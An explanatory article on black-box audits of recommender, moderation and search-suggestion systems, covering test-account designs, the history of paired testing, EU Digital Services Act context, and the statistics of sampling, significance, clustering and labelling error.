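# Black-box auditing of recommender, moderation and auto-completion systems: study designs, sampling and what the results can show

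## What a black-box audit is and which systems it tests

A black-box audit infers how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs, without access to its code, weights or internal data. Researchers and journalists run these audits on the algorithms of large online platforms that choose what appears in a feed, remove or restrict posts, or complete a half-typed search. Platforms seldom let outsiders examine the inner workings of these systems, so auditors submit inputs, record the outputs and compare the results.

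In December 2025, a team at a Slovak research institute ran two TikTok accounts that posed as young men in Germany interested in fitness, one aged 17 and the other 20. Software ran both accounts simultaneously for an hour a day over ten days, liking and bookmarking the fitness videos in each feed and skipping the rest. Advertising appeared in 5.14% of the 876 videos shown to the younger account and 22.81% of the 2,341 shown to the older one, according to Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. These were test accounts (often called sock puppets), which researchers create and run to see what a platform shows. They formed a matched pair, meaning they were alike in everything except the factor under test, here the date of birth.

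### Feeds, moderation and search suggestions

A recommender takes in a user's history and a pool of available content, and gives out an ordered list. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how it works. The system first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. A model then predicts, for each post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement by this particular viewer, such as a like, a reply or a repost. Filters before and after this step drop posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements and account suggestions. The ranking score has a simple form:

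score = f × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅)

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, each w is the weight X gives to that kind, and f is a product of adjustment factors. For a reply from an account the viewer does not follow, f is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 under the default settings. The default weights in the public code are all zero, and X does not publish the weights it uses, so nobody outside the company can compute an actual score.

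A moderation system takes in one item, such as a comment or an image, sometimes with information about its author, and returns a decision to leave it up, remove it, restrict it or attach a label. An auto-completion system takes in the first few characters of a search, usually with the language and location, and returns a short list of ways to finish it.

Some of these systems are easier to test than others. With a conventional moderation classifier, a researcher can submit the same sentence twice, submit it again with one word changed, and attribute any difference in the result to that word. Search suggestions are nearly as easy to test, since anyone can type the same prefix many times, often without an account. But they draw on what other people search for, so the list may change within a week.

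An auditor cannot repeat an identical test of a feed on the same account, because everything the account did before is part of the input. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that earlier recommendations also shaped that history, so user and algorithm form a feedback loop. Auditors have found partial ways around this. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from Kyrgyzstan, used each test account once and then discarded it, so that nothing carried over between runs. For TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced account cloning, in which several accounts start from a copy of the same initial run and then diverge.

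Feeds can diverge quickly even when accounts are set up the same way, as a small failed study of Facebook showed. A regional German television station had heard from followers that its page seemed to deliver them only "Blood & Crime" stories. To check, Krafft, Hauer and Zweig set up 30 accounts by hand, each following only the station (*Why do we need to be bots?*). The feeds differed after one day, and after three days no two accounts had received the same selection of posts, even ignoring order. Facebook began banning the accounts on the fourth day and none remained by the tenth, so the question about crime news went unanswered. Auditors use the term "noise floor" for how much outputs differ between identical inputs sent at the same time, and a difference must exceed it to count as an effect of whatever the audit is testing.

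Two things complicate the ranking from easy to hard. First, platforms have started to moderate with large language models. Bekavac and Mayer note that these models' labels are not reproducible in the way an older classifier's are, so even an auditor of moderation may have to repeat each test several times. Second, the systems overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) explains that YouTube uses one algorithm for some of its moderation decisions and another to recommend videos, but users see only the combined result. On X, the feed's code contains filters that act on labels from Grok, the company's language model. If a post fails to appear in a test account's feed, the auditor often cannot tell whether a filter removed it or the ranking placed it too low to appear.

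### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Matched-pair testing is much older than online platforms. According to Oh and Yinger, scholars and community groups first ran paired tests of housing markets in the 1950s. In these tests, equally qualified home-seekers from different groups make the same inquiry, and researchers compare how they fare. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, describe how British sociologists developed the technique in the 1960s. Daniel (1968) sent matched actors to apply for homes and jobs. In 1969, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with pairs of written applications.

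Using letters instead of live testers addressed a weakness in the earlier method. Two people never differ in race alone, and testers who expect discrimination may help to produce it. The economists Heckman and Siegelman called the matching of testers the method's "Achilles heel". With letters, the researcher controls every word and can alternate which letter carries which name. Test accounts give researchers the same kind of control.

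Heckman and Siegelman also objected that some trait the researchers never recorded might explain the result, a problem that using letters does not remove. Riach and Rich replied that the critics had failed to name such a trait. Such traits are easy to name on a platform, where two accounts can differ in their network address, browser or e-mail provider (Krafft and colleagues used several providers for their 30 accounts). The auditor does not know which of these the system takes into account.

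Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using audit studies to test internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents and tuned to list its own flights first. The company's president defended this before Congress as the whole purpose of building the system, and in 1984 a US regulator ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues contrasted algorithm audits with earlier housing studies, which approached many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit tests one company, which may notice, object and block the accounts used. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define the method as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions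 about its inner workings and possible effects.

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs:

- Code audit: researchers obtain the source code and examine it.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers survey users about their normal use of a platform, or collect records of it.
- Scraping audit: a program sends repeated queries and stores the answers, without posing as a user.
- Sock-puppet audit: programs impersonate users, with traits that the researchers assign.
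- Crowdsourced audit: real people, paid or volunteer, carry out the researchers' queries.

Later work has added to the list or split its entries:

- Carrier-puppet audit: the impersonated users alter the real system, and effects may reach real people, in the definition that Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, gives.
- API audit: a program draws data through an interface that the platform provides for the purpose, which the Ada Lovelace Institute separates from scraping.
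- Donated data: users hand over platform exports, browser-extension records or screenshots, all of which *FairFare* (2025) counts as crowdsourcing.
- Agent-driven test accounts: an AI agent operates the account, because accounts that follow fixed rules behave too predictably, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits* argues.

All of these except the code audit are black-box methods. They can be useful even where code is available. Sandvig and colleagues doubted in 2014 that anyone could identify harmful behaviour from the source code of a large system, since the behaviour also depends on the data. The code X released supports this view to a fair degree. In roughly 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where running code relies on a model, list or setting that X did not publish, including the ranking models and the weights. Code audits are also very rare. A 2025 review of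 176 audit studies, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one. Black-box methods can establish how a system behaves, but usually not why.

The 2014 paper's advice on which black-box design to prefer has held up less well. It favoured crowdsourcing and described test accounts as mostly unworkable, because US computer-misuse law might treat them as unauthorized access. For Facebook, Krafft and colleagues preferred test accounts because they respected privacy, whereas a volunteer could not share the television station's posts without sharing the whole of a very personal feed.

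### What counts as bias, and what as systemic risk

Bandy sorted 62 audits by the kind of problem they looked for. Of these, 29 looked for distortion (roughly, a skewed picture of the available information), 21 for discrimination, and the rest for exploitation or misjudgement. "Bias" can describe many of these problems, and auditors use the word to mean either different treatment of similar cases or unequal outcomes between groups.

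A system can treat two groups equally and still produce unequal outcomes, or the reverse. Suppose groups A and B each write 100 posts, and a filter removes every post that contains a certain slang word. The word occurs in 30 of A's posts and 5 of B's. Group A loses six times as many posts, yet an auditor who submits the same post under an A name and a B name gets the same result. Now suppose the word occurs in 20 of A's posts and 10 of B's, and a different filter removes half of A's posts with the word and all of B's. Each group loses 10 posts, so the outcomes are equal even though the filter treats the groups differently.

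A matched-pair test would detect bias in the second filter but not the first, while a count of removals by group would detect it only in the first. A finding of "no bias" is therefore of little use unless the auditor states which sense of bias was meant. A measured difference is also not necessarily wrong. TikTok treated the accounts differently because of age, but EU law forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, so complying with the law would produce some difference of that sort.

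That law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, the strictest of which apply only to those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the society-wide harms listed in the act. Bekavac and Mayer summarise them as the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. The act lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Audits of systemic risks need to estimate how often a problem occurs and whom it affects, because one wrongly deleted post is not a systemic risk.

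The DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit, which is easily confused with a black-box audit, such as a test with matched accounts, because both are called audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that professional-services firms carried out the first round of the yearly audits under ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work. These audits belong to the tradition of financial and compliance auditing.

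### The steps of an audit, and where errors enter

Any black-box audit has six steps: asking a question, choosing inputs, collecting the outputs, labelling them, making comparisons and drawing inferences. Krafft and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into access to the system, data collection, cleaning, analysis and presentation, and note that errors can enter at every stage. The TikTok study describes its procedure in enough detail to show what such errors look like.

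An audit's result depends heavily on how its question is defined. Solarova and colleagues asked whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising. The DSA counts content as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it, and the 17-year-old fitness account received no such ads. The result was different for creators' own commercial posts, which were mostly unlabelled. For these, the study's estimand, the exact quantity it set out to estimate, was the share of ads matching the account's interest minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 17-year-old fitness account, 40 of 45 ads were about fitness, compared with 10 of 192 for the other accounts, a difference of 88.89% − 5.21% = 83.68 percentage points.

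An audit's inputs are flawed when the test accounts don't resemble those of real users. Each test account had one interest, acquired in a single day of searching and watching, whereas real teenagers have several interests and years of history. The only explicit sign of age was the date of birth on TikTok's registration form. If the platform also infers age from behaviour, the two accounts may have given it less evidence of an age difference than the accounts of a real 17-year-old and a real 20-year-old would.

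Bans ended Krafft and colleagues' study during data collection. Collection can also fail in less obvious ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a small change to a website's layout can break a scraping program, and Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok's labels for paid ads sometimes differed between the app and the desktop site.

People or a model must then label the outputs. A vision-language model classified the 7,095 TikTok videos using three frames from each. Two of the researchers checked 113 of the videos by hand; one agreed with the model's ad type in 90.3% of cases and the other in 88.5%. The team dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because the model performed so badly on it. Agreement of about 90% could still leave many ads uncounted. The model put 5,749 videos in the "no advertisement" class, and if one in ten of those did contain an ad, the true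 total would be about 575 higher than the 1,346 the study counted. Such errors could easily shift the percentages, but they would have to fall very unevenly between the accounts to produce the large gaps in the results.

The measured difference between two accounts depends on the denominator. The older fitness account saw about 4.4 times as much advertising as the younger one as a share of videos, but nearly 12 times as much per hour of use (534 ads against 45), because the older account's videos were shorter and more of them fitted into an hour. The team ran the accounts simultaneously, which at least rules out the time of day as an explanation.

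Even a careful study can claim too much. Solarova and colleagues consider their findings generalizable to further topics and locations, which is hard to accept from three pairs of accounts in one country, with a single account for each combination of age and interest. The results also differed between pairs. Among accounts interested in beauty, the minor saw a larger share of advertising than the adult, 25.96% against 22.61%. Without duplicate accounts, the study cannot show how much identical accounts would differ by chance, although the contrast in paid fitness ads, 301 to none, is probably too large to be chance. The feeds alone also cannot show whether the 84-point profiling effect came from deliberate targeting. A recommender that treated an unlabelled supplement ad as just another fitness video would produce much the same number as one that deliberately aimed the ad at teenagers.

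## What a limited number of queries can establish: the statistics of an audit

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that a difference in outputs between two accounts never strictly establishes that the platform treated them differently. Even if the output changes when an auditor changes one input, the input may have had no effect, because a system that played back a fixed sequence of outputs regardless of input could have produced the same record. Software testers avoid this problem by resetting a program and running it again from the same state, but nobody outside the company can reset a platform.

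An auditor can, however, repeat the comparison with many accounts, randomly assigning each to one of two groups. If the two groups keep seeing different things, coincidence becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of accounts grows. A statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

### The null hypothesis and the burden of proof

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the system complies with some requirement, and rejects it only when the evidence would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true. For example, the requirement might be that a platform must not show younger users a larger share of harmful videos than older users. The test statistic, a single number computed from the data, could then be the share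 of harmful videos in the younger accounts' feeds minus the share in the older accounts' feeds. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if this difference is larger than chance could plausibly explain.

This procedure can lead to two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding that a platform breaks the rules when it in fact complies, and by convention auditors limit the probability of this to 5%, the significance level. A false negative is a failure to detect a platform that does not comply. The probability of detecting such a platform is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter significance level always reduces power. Both probabilities depend on assumptions about how the data arose, for example that the videos in the sample are independent of one another, which is badly wrong for feeds.

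Cen and Alur mainly argue that the choice of null hypothesis is as much a legal matter as a statistical one, because it determines who bears the burden of proof. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. By their account, the law requires statistical significance without specifying which hypothesis the audit should reject. If the law presumes compliance, an employer benefits from supplying as little data as possible, since a small amount will rarely overturn the presumption, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives the employer an incentive to supply more.

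Whether a platform passes an audit can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 2 percentage points, and an audit of 1,000 videos per group finds that 6% of the younger accounts' videos are harmful and 5% of the older accounts'. The measured gap is 1 point, but allowing for chance, and treating the videos as independent, the true gap could easily lie between −0.7 and 2.7 points. Because that range includes values above and below 2 points, the platform passes if the auditor has to prove that the gap is above 2 points, and fails if the platform has to prove that it is below 2 points. With 10,000 videos per group and the same percentages, the range shrinks to roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the platform passes under both rules.

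A result of "no significant difference" also does not show equal treatment, because a significance test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it, as Cen and Alur point out. To show that two groups get similar treatment, an auditor has to name a tolerance, as in the example, and collect enough data to show that the gap lies within it.

### Measuring the noise floor

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) reports the classic measurement of a noise floor, the difference in results between identical accounts. In the autumn of 2012, the researchers paid 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, two dollars each to let a web page run 80 Google searches from their own logged-in accounts. The searches went through the researchers' server, which started two scripts for each query to run the same search at the same moment from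 fresh Google accounts with almost no history.

The two fresh accounts should have received the same results, so the rate at which their results differed was the noise floor. The participants' results differed from those of the fresh accounts more often than this. The excess, which averaged 11.7% of results, counts as personalisation. Results near the top of the page varied less than those further down. Searches for shops, such as "gap" and "home depot", were among the most personalised, and factual searches, such as "what is gout", were among the least.

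The noise had several sources. Google updates its index constantly, different data centres can hold different versions of it, and the company runs experiments on some of its users. The researchers dealt with the first two by running each search on all accounts at the same time and sending every request to one Google address. The previous search also affected results. Someone who looked up "hawaii" and then the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got a result about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after about ten minutes, so the scripts waited eleven minutes between searches. At that pace a list of 120 queries takes 22 hours, so an account can get through it only once a day, even where the platform sets no request limit.

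To find out which traits caused the personalisation, Hannak and colleagues set up test accounts that differed in one trait at a time, plus one extra account that duplicated another. Each account ran the 120 queries daily for a week. Only being logged in and the location suggested by the network address changed the results by more than the noise. Searches from different US states typically differed by about one result on the page. Gender, age, browser and a week of artificial search history made no measurable difference.

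Those null results are tentative. One duplicate pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise, the noise could mask a small effect, and the researchers wanted to run longer experiments on search history. The location result is solid, but location can also distort an audit by accident. Of 22 machines that the team rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, nine received British results, apparently because Google had placed their IP addresses in the United Kingdom. An auditor who happened to run all the "female" accounts on those nine machines and all the "male" accounts on the others would have reported a large effect of gender.

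### A permutation test on matched pairs

Random assignment protects against accidents of this kind and also makes a simple test possible. Suppose an auditor sets up eight matched pairs of test accounts and tosses a coin to decide which account in each pair gets the later date of birth. After a week, the auditor subtracts the share of harmful content in the older account's feed from the share in the younger account's. The eight differences, in percentage points, are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1. They add up to 22, an average of 2.75 points.

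If the date of birth had no effect, the coin tosses determined only the signs of the differences, not their sizes. Eight tosses give 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. Only three of them produce a total of 22 or more: the observed pattern, the one with all signs positive (24), and the one in which the other 1 is negative instead. By symmetry, three more produce a total of −22 or less. The p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least this extreme, is therefore 6/256 = 0.023. This is below 5%, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

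This is a permutation test, which suits audits because it does not require accounts to be independent, and on platforms they often aren't. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* compared a browser that collected Google ads by itself with one that did so alongside seven others. Over ten rounds, the browser running alone received 37 different ads and the other received 25. Three repetitions all went the same way. Accounts that compete for ads from the same advertisers' budgets are not independent, and many textbook formulas fail for them. The permutation test remains valid because, if the treatment has no effect, relabelling the accounts changes nothing, however much they interfere with each other.

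The same approach works for groups larger than pairs. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) studied Google's ads with a tool named AdFisher. The researchers' equipment could run only ten simulated users at a time, and ads change from hour to hour. They therefore ran the ten users in each block simultaneously, assigned treatments at random within the block, and later reshuffled the labels only within blocks. One block of ten, split five and five, allows 252 assignments, and two blocks allow 63,504. With many blocks, there are too many possible reshufflings to check them all, so the tool samples from them.

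With AdFisher, researchers did not have to specify in advance what sort of difference to look for. It trained a classifier on some of the blocks to predict, from the ads alone, which treatment a simulated user had received, and used the classifier's accuracy on the remaining blocks as the test statistic. One difference it found was that simulated men saw ads for coaching towards highly paid jobs more often than simulated women did. The study's claim is only that such effects exist, not that ordinary users typically experience them, and its data could not show whether Google or the advertisers were responsible.

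A permutation test on k pairs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/2ᵏ. Five pairs that all differ in the same direction give 0.0625, which misses the 5% level, and six give 0.031. The TikTok advertising audit by Solarova and colleagues had three pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and no such test could confirm even the stark contrast the audit found.

### Why accounts matter more than videos

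The usual way to plan an audit is to decide which difference would matter and then work out how much data it takes to detect it. Suppose 5% of the videos shown to older accounts are harmful, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 8% among younger accounts, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power. If the videos are independent, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

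where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that go with 5% significance and 80% power. The first factor is about 7.85. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula becomes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,056 videos per group. If each account watches 250 videos, five accounts per group would seem to be plenty.

They are nowhere near enough. An account that meets one harmful video early may get many more, while its twin gets none. Videos from the same feed resemble each other, and each additional one adds less information than a video from a fresh account would. Statisticians measure the resemblance by the within-account correlation ρ, which is 0 when the videos in a feed are independent and 1 when they are all alike. The design effect gives the factor by which the sample has to grow:

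design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each account supplies m = 250 videos, even a small correlation of 0.05 between videos from the same account multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.05 = 13.45. The audit then needs 1,056 × 13.45, or about 14,200, videos in each group, which takes 57 accounts instead of 5.

The 250 videos from one account carry as much information as about 19 independent ones. Running the accounts for longer adds little, because with ρ = 0.05 no account can provide more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent videos. The audit therefore needs at least 53 accounts per group, even if each of them watches for a year. With only 50 videos per account, the design effect falls to 3.45 and 73 accounts per group are enough. That is 16 more accounts, but about 3,650 videos to label instead of 14,250. However, 50 videos may be too few for the feed to adapt to the account,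 in which case the shorter audit would measure what the feed recommends before it has adapted.

Auditors don't know ρ before they collect data. In the example, the required number of accounts per group would fall to 15 if ρ were 0.01 and rise to 215 if it were 0.2. A pilot with several identical accounts gives a first estimate of ρ and also measures the noise floor.

If the auditor uses five accounts per group anyway, the power drops to about 13%, so the audit will usually miss the gap. The result can reach significance only if the measured gap exceeds 7 points, so any significant estimate will be more than twice the true gap of 3.

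An audit that puts the same prompt to a model five times under each of two conditions can miss even a large effect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, simulated the statistical power of this design. In the simulation, an answer from one condition beat an answer from the other 47 percentage points more often than the reverse, but a standard rank test detected this large effect only 15% to 19% of the time.

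### What zero findings can show

An auditor can prove some violations with a single query and no statistics. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a flight search site that declares it sorts flights by price. If one search lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one, the auditor can present the results as proof that the declaration is false.

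An auditor who finds no violation cannot rule one out, because a real system has far more possible inputs than an auditor can query. Le Merrer and colleagues write that an auditor who has made N queries without a violation typically has a guarantee that the empirical probability of a violation is below 1/N. This is correct for the sample but too generous as a bound on the system's behaviour, because a system that breaks the rule once in every 300 cases has a 37% chance of passing 300 random queries without a violation.

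If an audit finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% probability. For 300 queries, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound for N queries is 3/N. Zero harmful videos out of 300 therefore means that the rate is probably under 1%, but on a platform that serves a billion videos a day, a rate of 1% would mean ten million harmful videos a day.

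The calculation again assumes independence. If the 300 videos came from three accounts with 100 each, and ρ is 0.05 as before, they provide about as much information as 50 independent videos, and the bound rises to roughly 6%. The bound also applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the queries. For example, 300 clean results for English-language searches put no bound on the rate of problems in Slovak searches.

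### Many comparisons and early looks

Audits rarely make only one comparison. An auditor who studies four topics in five countries has twenty comparisons to test. If the platform treats everyone alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the twenty needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. With matched pairs and a permutation test, reaching that threshold requires at least ten pairs per comparison.

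The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. Auditors looking for leads to study further can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. With 20 tests, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the others are large, all four count as findings, whereas Bonferroni would keep only the first. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of how coordinated content spreads through recommenders, also corrected for the false discovery rate. It ran each condition with ten random seeds, so no p-value could fall below 2/2¹⁰ = 0.00195. Six comparisons still had adjusted p-values of 0.0032, while the three random controls stayed above 0.45.

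AdFisher instead avoided the problem by searching freely for patterns in one part of the data and then running a single test on the other part. This works well if there is enough data to split. Cen and Alur warn that corrections become harder when the number of audits is not fixed beforehand, or when earlier results decide which audits come next. Regulators who monitor a platform for years will face this difficulty.

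Checking the results as they come in creates the same problem in a less visible form. An auditor who runs a test after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result is more likely to report a false positive, because each test is another chance to get one. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) ran repeated permutation tests without a correction on credit, census and health insurance data, and got far more false positives than the nominal level allowed. In the few cases where these tests were faster than the alternatives, their false positive rate was above one half.

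Chugg and colleagues' own method lets the auditor look after every observation. They imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system is unfair. Each round brings one output from each group, Y₀ and Y₁, with values between 0 and 1, and the sceptic's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁)]

The sceptic must choose the stake λ, which lies between −½ and ½, before seeing the round's outputs. If the system treats both groups alike, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the sceptic cannot expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results and whenever they stop.

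In the running example, each output is 1 for a harmful video and 0 for a harmless one, so the wealth changes only when exactly one of the two videos is harmful. With true shares of 8% and 5%, only the younger account gets a harmful video in 7.6% of rounds, and only the older account does in 4.6%. A sceptic who stakes λ = 0.25 on the younger accounts would need about 800 rounds on average to reach 20, somewhat fewer than the 1,056 videos per group in the fixed design. With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic's wealth would shrink towards zero in the long run even though the platform is unfair, because the losses would outweigh the more frequent wins. The right stake depends on the unknown gap between the shares, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each round using the results so far. Learning the stake this way takes some extra rounds.

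The expected time to rejection grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the groups, so halving the gap at least quadruples the time. If the auditor allows a tolerance ε, the time depends on Δ − ε instead, and a 3-point gap with a 2-point tolerance takes about as long to prove as a 1-point gap with none. The method also works for a system that is fair at first and changes later. This matters because a platform's behaviour can shift between studies, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found when it repeated older experiments after three years.

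Clustering is still a problem when testing by betting. The guarantee requires that, under the null hypothesis, each new round is fair given all earlier rounds. Two identical accounts whose feeds have diverged by chance break this condition, because the next harmful video will probably appear in the feed that already has more of them. Each round of a feed audit should therefore use a new pair of accounts, with the share of harmful videos in each feed as its result.

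### Errors in the labels

All the calculations so far suppose that the labels are correct. A labeller's sensitivity is the share of harmful videos that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless videos that it leaves alone. If both are known, the auditor can correct the observed share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of the videos in a feed, the true share of harmful videos is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of every 1,000 videos, the labeller correctly flags 32 of the 40 harmful ones. It also flags 48 harmless videos, because its 5% error rate applies to the other 960.

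The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the two error rates, which auditors usually estimate from a small sample checked by hand. If the 95% specificity came from 100 harmless videos, its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 9%. With 2,000 harmless videos, the range narrows to roughly 3–5%. A plain agreement rate, like the one Solarova and colleagues reported, mixes sensitivity with specificity, so auditors cannot use it for the correction.

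Labelling errors also make real differences harder to detect. With this labeller, a true rise from 5% to 8% appears as a rise from 8.75% to 11%, and detecting it takes about 2,750 independent videos per group instead of 1,056. That increase is predictable, but errors that differ between the groups are a more serious problem because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the true share is 5% in both groups, but the specificity is 95% for one group's videos and 92% for the other's, perhaps because the second group watches more videos in slang that the model handles badly. The observed shares will be 8.75% and 11.6%, and collecting more data will only make this false gap of nearly 3 points more statistically significant. The remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each group, which doubles the manual checking.

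### Limits that better methods cannot remove

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out when choosing queries more cleverly can reduce these sample sizes. They studied demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive decision, such as approving a loan. To estimate it within an error ε by random sampling, an auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. In the least favourable case, a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 770 queries per group, and a margin of 1 point takes about 19,200.

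An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers can sometimes need far fewer of them. Suppose the company's model computes a weighted sum of d features and approves everyone whose total exceeds a threshold. The auditor can vary one feature at a time and find the point where the decision flips by halving the search interval with each query. The number of queries needed is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the precision. For a model with ten features, that is a large saving. For this type of model, with normally distributed populations, Yan and Zhang proved that no method can use substantially fewer queries than whichever of the two approaches needs fewer.

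When the class of possible models is complex enough relative to the required precision, random sampling is sometimes already close to optimal, so adaptive querying can save few or no queries. This probably applies to feeds and moderation systems, which use very large models whose form the auditor does not know. Adaptive querying also requires the auditor to be able to submit any input, which is realistic for a comment filter but not for a feed that depends on weeks of viewing.

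Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extended the theory to any number of groups and settled a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. Their auditor learns only how a model's decisions compare across groups, without reconstructing the model. The number of queries it needs depends on how many of these comparisons a model could change individually while leaving the others unchanged. Companies have an interest in this approach because an audit that reconstructs a model also reveals it to the auditor. But Ajarra and Basu found that the less the answers reveal about the model, the harder it is to audit reliably.

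These estimates may not hold if the company changes its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang considered a company that answers every query truthfully, then changes its model but keeps the decisions the auditor has seen. If a group has 10,000 possible applicants and the model could treat them in any pattern, about 16 random queries are enough to estimate the approval rate within 25 percentage points. But the company could later reverse the other 9,984 decisions without contradicting any answer it gave. An estimate that stays within 25 points however the company changes the unseen decisions would take about 5,000 queries. The auditor needs fewer queries if the model has a simple known form, because changing some decisions then forces changes in others.

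A platform might also recognise the auditor and give better answers during the audit than its users get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analysed what an auditor can still prove in that situation in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. Query answers alone are not enough, because they can look perfectly fair and be unrelated to the service that users receive. The auditor also needs independent knowledge of what an honest system would answer, such as a collection of posts that any reasonable moderation filter should let through. If the answers look fair but depart too far from that knowledge, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

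Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that the auditor's reference data has to be private, because a platform that knows the data can always find answers that appear both fair and honest. Even private data offers only partial protection. In experiments with up to 5,000 queries, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide shrank towards zero on an easy task, where untampered models rarely make mistakes. On harder tasks, the platform could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor made, because untampered models err so often that tampering looks like ordinary error. Deciding what counts as harmful or misleading content is closer to these harder tasks.

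These results describe the worst case, in which the platform receives all the auditor's queries at once and knows whose they are. Regulators who must announce an audit in advance are close to this case. Auditors whose test accounts pass for ordinary users are better placed, because the platform cannot give special answers to accounts it cannot tell from its customers'. To check that the accounts do pass, an auditor needs evidence from outside the audit, such as records of what real users saw over the same period, because a larger sample cannot establish it.

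## Repeated queries: audits of auto-completion and search suggestions

Search suggestions are easy to audit, since a query seldom requires an account. The results are harder to interpret, because a list of suggestions depends on both what people type and what the company removes.

### How an engine produces its suggestions

Google has said that its search suggestions depend on how often other people have searched for a phrase, the user's language and location, and which searches are currently popular (Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, 2019, *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions*).

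Location alone can change the suggestions a user sees. Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work* gives the example of a user in Orange County, California, who searched for coupons and got a suggestion for an event at a nearby amusement park. With the location set to Des Moines, Iowa, Google suggested the electronics chain Best Buy instead, and the British version of Google suggested the supermarket Tesco. News can also change suggestions. Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, collected suggestions in ten countries. After the German chancellor Angela Merkel trembled at a public event in June 2019, suggestions about her health appeared in Germany and France, but not in Portugal or in the Dutch-language lists from Belgium.

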